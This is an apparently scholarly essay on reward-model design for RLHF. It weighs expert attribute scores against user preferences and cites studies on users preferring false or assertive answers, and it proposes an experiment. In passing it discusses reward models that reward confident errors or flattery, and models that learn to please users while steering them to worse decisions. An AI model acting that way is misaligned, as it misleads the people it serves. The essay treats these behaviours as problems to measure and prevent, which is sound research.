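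Users' deference to a verdict matters less here than in that experiment. The developer wants users to accept the findings on accuracy and say how much accuracy matters to them, so deference does harm only when the findings are wrong. A specialist should be wrong less often than an AI on its 280 hardest sentences.

Informed users might still prefer the false answer. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, showed workers on Mechanical Turk two versions of a ChatGPT answer, one plain and one with true statements in bold and false ones crossed out. The workers preferred the plain version 60% of the time. When they also had to say afterwards whether one of the answer's sentences was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong, the share fell to 51%.

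This is weak evidence that people don't mind falsehoods. Both versions contained the same statements, and anyone who had seen the marked version already knew which were false. Participants may have chosen the plain version only because crossed-out text is ugly, and they did describe the plain version as neater.

Another experiment by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues is harder to explain away. Participants read two answers about a recent event, knowing that one was false and that in the other ChatGPT admitted it might not know. The text reports that participants chose the false answer in 247 of 355 cases (70%), but the breakdown by gender assigns those 247 choices to the admission, so one of the two must be mislabelled. The text is probably right, because a version with a follow-up question gave a similar result (68%). Still, the participants hadn't asked the questions and had no use for the answers,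 and people who needed the information might choose differently.

### Setting a minimum, or changing the weights

A developer could instead set a minimum accuracy score that applies whatever users prefer. Suppose experts score accuracy from 0 to 10 and the reward model rejects anything under 7. This rules out the worst answers, but the old weights still apply to the rest. An answer with 7 for accuracy and 9 for assertiveness scores 0.6 × 7 + 9 = 13.2, while one with 9 for accuracy and 7 for assertiveness scores 12.4. Training would therefore push the model towards assertive answers that barely meet the minimum. A higher minimum would reduce this effect, but on hard questions no substantive answer might meet it, and the model would have to learn to say that it doesn't know.

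The developer could also change the weights, setting assertiveness to 0 and raising accuracy to 2, but it would be hard to know that these numbers are right. Users who notice accuracy perfectly, value it at 0.6 and enjoy an assertive tone at 1.0 would make exactly the same choices as the users in the example. Setting assertiveness to 0 would remove something they want. The developer couldn't tell the two groups apart from ordinary choices, however many it collected.

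Also asking users to rate how accurate each answer seems might help separate taste from perceived accuracy. The developer can estimate k and c by comparing those ratings with the experts' scores, and then estimate w from how strongly perceived accuracy predicts choices. Any weight that assertiveness still has after accounting for perceived accuracy is a sign of taste. The method assumes that users rate accuracy separately from how much they like the answer, which Hosking and colleagues' crowd raters didn't always do.

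Removing assertiveness from the list before fitting would give different weights from setting its weight to 0 afterwards. Attributes that tend to go with it, such as level of detail, would take on part of its weight, and accuracy's weight could change too. If assertiveness falls by 0.4 points for each extra point of accuracy in the training answers, accuracy's fitted weight drops from 0.6 to about 0.2.

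### Who should decide the trade-offs?

Changing a weight means overruling users, and whether a developer may do that depends on the role the users were meant to play. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Raters can be extensions of the designers, applying the designers' standards to cases the designers don't have time to judge. The designers may then overrule them freely. Raters can also be sources of evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. Finally, they can be authorities, with some right to decide because they represent the wider population.

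The raters' role determines whom to hire and how to check their work. High agreement is a good sign when raters are applying the designers' standards or reporting facts, but not when they are supposed to reflect a divided public. Coyne treats whether a drug dose is correct as a matter of factual evidence, and whether a word is offensive as a matter of evidence about community standards. He gives representative raters the authority to decide whether a model should take a stance on political controversies. He leaves tone mostly to the designers, because the model is their product.

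Coyne recommends separate feedback schemes for separate qualities, which is half of the split design. People who know the subject would then judge accuracy. He leaves open how much accuracy should count relative to brevity or warmth, but adds that developers can ask which of the three roles should decide this.

In a split design, users' overall preferences could be evidence of what users want or an exercise of authority. If they are evidence, the weight of 1.0 on assertiveness is a measurement error, and the developer should correct it. If they are an exercise of authority, the developer shouldn't just substitute another number, but can give users the experts' findings and ask them again. People who click a thumbs-up button have a poor claim to authority in Coyne's sense, because they aren't a random or representative group.

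Coyne also warns developers against claiming one role while playing another. A company that announced that its users had chosen the weights, then quietly changed the ones it disliked, would keep control while appearing to share responsibility.

A sensible rule would be to ask who is harmed by a bad trade-off. An answer that is too long wastes a minute of the reader's time, so informed users can decide how much length should count, perhaps each for themselves. But a wrong dose may harm a patient who never saw the answer, so users' willingness to tolerate errors is a poor reason to give accuracy less weight.

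### A test on taste

Experts have a weaker claim when no fact can show that they are right. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 famous authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote passages from the same instructions. For 30 living authors, the researchers also trained a copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. The writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. They chose the AI passage this often:

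| Question | Prompted AI, writers | Prompted AI, general readers | AI trained on the author, writers | AI trained on the author, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | 27% | 57% | 58% | 70% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% | 74% | 80% |

(The figures for prompted AI are converted from the paper's odds ratios. Those ratios divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds, so they look more dramatic than the shares. A 70% share becomes (70/30)², or about 5.4.)

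On the prompted passages, writers and general readers disagreed about which was better written. The more strongly a detection program marked a passage as AI-written, the less likely the writers were to choose it, partly because of its clichés. General readers didn't penalise such passages. If writers scored attributes such as clichés and general readers' choices set the weights, clichés would probably get a weight near zero, and the model would go on producing them. That might satisfy a publisher selling to those readers, but it wouldn't satisfy a literary magazine.

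A single set of weights would also describe few individual general readers well. Their agreement on the quality of the prompted passages was barely above chance (kappa 0.08), while the writers had a kappa of 0.41. Chakrabarty and colleagues reasonably attribute the low figure to diverse tastes, but careless choices would also lower it.

Both groups preferred the AI passages once the model had trained on an author's books, and the gap between the groups on quality shrank from 30 points to 12. Better training material reduced the disagreement without anyone having to decide whose taste should count. The writers were judging their colleagues' work, never their own, which may have led them to rate the human passages more favorably. The study didn't train any model on the readers' choices, so it can't show which group's feedback would produce better prose.

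### What the list of attributes leaves out

Experts can score only the attributes on their list. If users value something else, such as whether an answer fits their budget, the formula will leave it out or give its weight to a listed attribute that tends to occur with it. A developer can estimate how much is missing by comparing how well the formula and an ordinary reward model predict new choices. If the ordinary model does much better, either the list is incomplete or the ordinary model has picked up biases that the list excludes.

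Adding a term that learns whatever the list leaves out would improve the predictions. But that term could also learn to reward assertiveness, flattery or anything else the developer had set to zero. Developers therefore sometimes have to accept an incomplete list to keep a bias out.

Attributes can also interact. Informed users might like an assertive tone in a correct answer and dislike it in a wrong one. Suppose assertiveness raises a correct answer's rating by one point and lowers a wrong answer's by one point, and half the answers are correct. A weighted sum would give assertiveness a weight of 0, so the reward model would not penalize a model for stating its errors confidently. A term for accuracy × assertiveness would fix this case, but 14 attributes have 91 pairs, and each pair needs enough informed comparisons to estimate its weight.

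The weights may also vary with the question. In Search Arena, length had a weight of 0.334 overall but only 0.156 when people wanted to look up a fact. *PrefPalette* (2025) trains a separate predictor for each attribute and, like ArmoRM, weights the attributes by context, which again makes the weights harder to inspect.

### An experiment that would decide it

To test the split design, researchers would need to vary the source of the attribute scores and the source of the preferences independently. Crowd raters, domain experts and an AI fact-checker could each score the same answers on the same attributes. The users who wrote the questions would give overall preferences, and a random half of them would see the experts' findings first. Domain experts would give overall preferences too. Pairing each of the three sources of scores with each of the three sets of preferences would produce nine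 reward models.

The answers should present the same claims in both cautious and assertive tones, and at several levels of accuracy and length. Otherwise the regression couldn't separate these attributes reliably. The researchers would also need reward models trained on each set of preferences alone, and one that uses expert scores with weights set in advance by the developer. The most informative comparisons would be these:

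| Comparison | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|
| Expert scores or crowd scores, with the same users' preferences | Better measurement improves the model by itself |
| Informed or uninformed users, with the same expert scores | Users' misperceptions had distorted the weights |
| Expert scores with users' preferences, or those preferences alone | Adding experts helps |
| Expert scores with users' preferences, or with the developer's weights | Adding users helps |

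The researchers would then train copies of one language model against each reward model, at several values of β, because a bias that is barely noticeable under light training can dominate under heavy training. Specialists who hadn't supplied any labels would check the answers for accuracy without knowing which model had written each one.

New users would also try the models on tasks with a result that someone can check later, such as choosing a phone contract. Liang and colleagues' measure would suit these tasks. It gives −1 for a purchase that fails the user's requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price that would have met the requirement divided by the price paid, so paying £50 when £40 would have been enough scores 0.8. Their study with human participants also recorded how often people regretted their decisions. Researchers should also record satisfaction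 straight after the conversation, to detect whether a model has learned to please users while leading them to worse decisions.

Checking accuracy would be the main expense. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 83% between two models, the usual formula gives about 2,600 checked answers from each, or fewer if both answer the same questions. At ten minutes per answer, that is over 430 hours of specialists' time per model. A cheaper first version could train five models: one on uninformed users' preferences alone, and one on each of the four pairings of expert or crowd scores with informed or uninformed users' preferences.

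If the perceived-accuracy formula is roughly right, adding expert scores to uninformed users' preferences should improve accuracy little or not at all, and most of the improvement should appear when users are informed. A large gain without informing users would be evidence against the formula and for the original argument. It would suggest that ordinary reward models had been failing to learn how much users already care about the truth.
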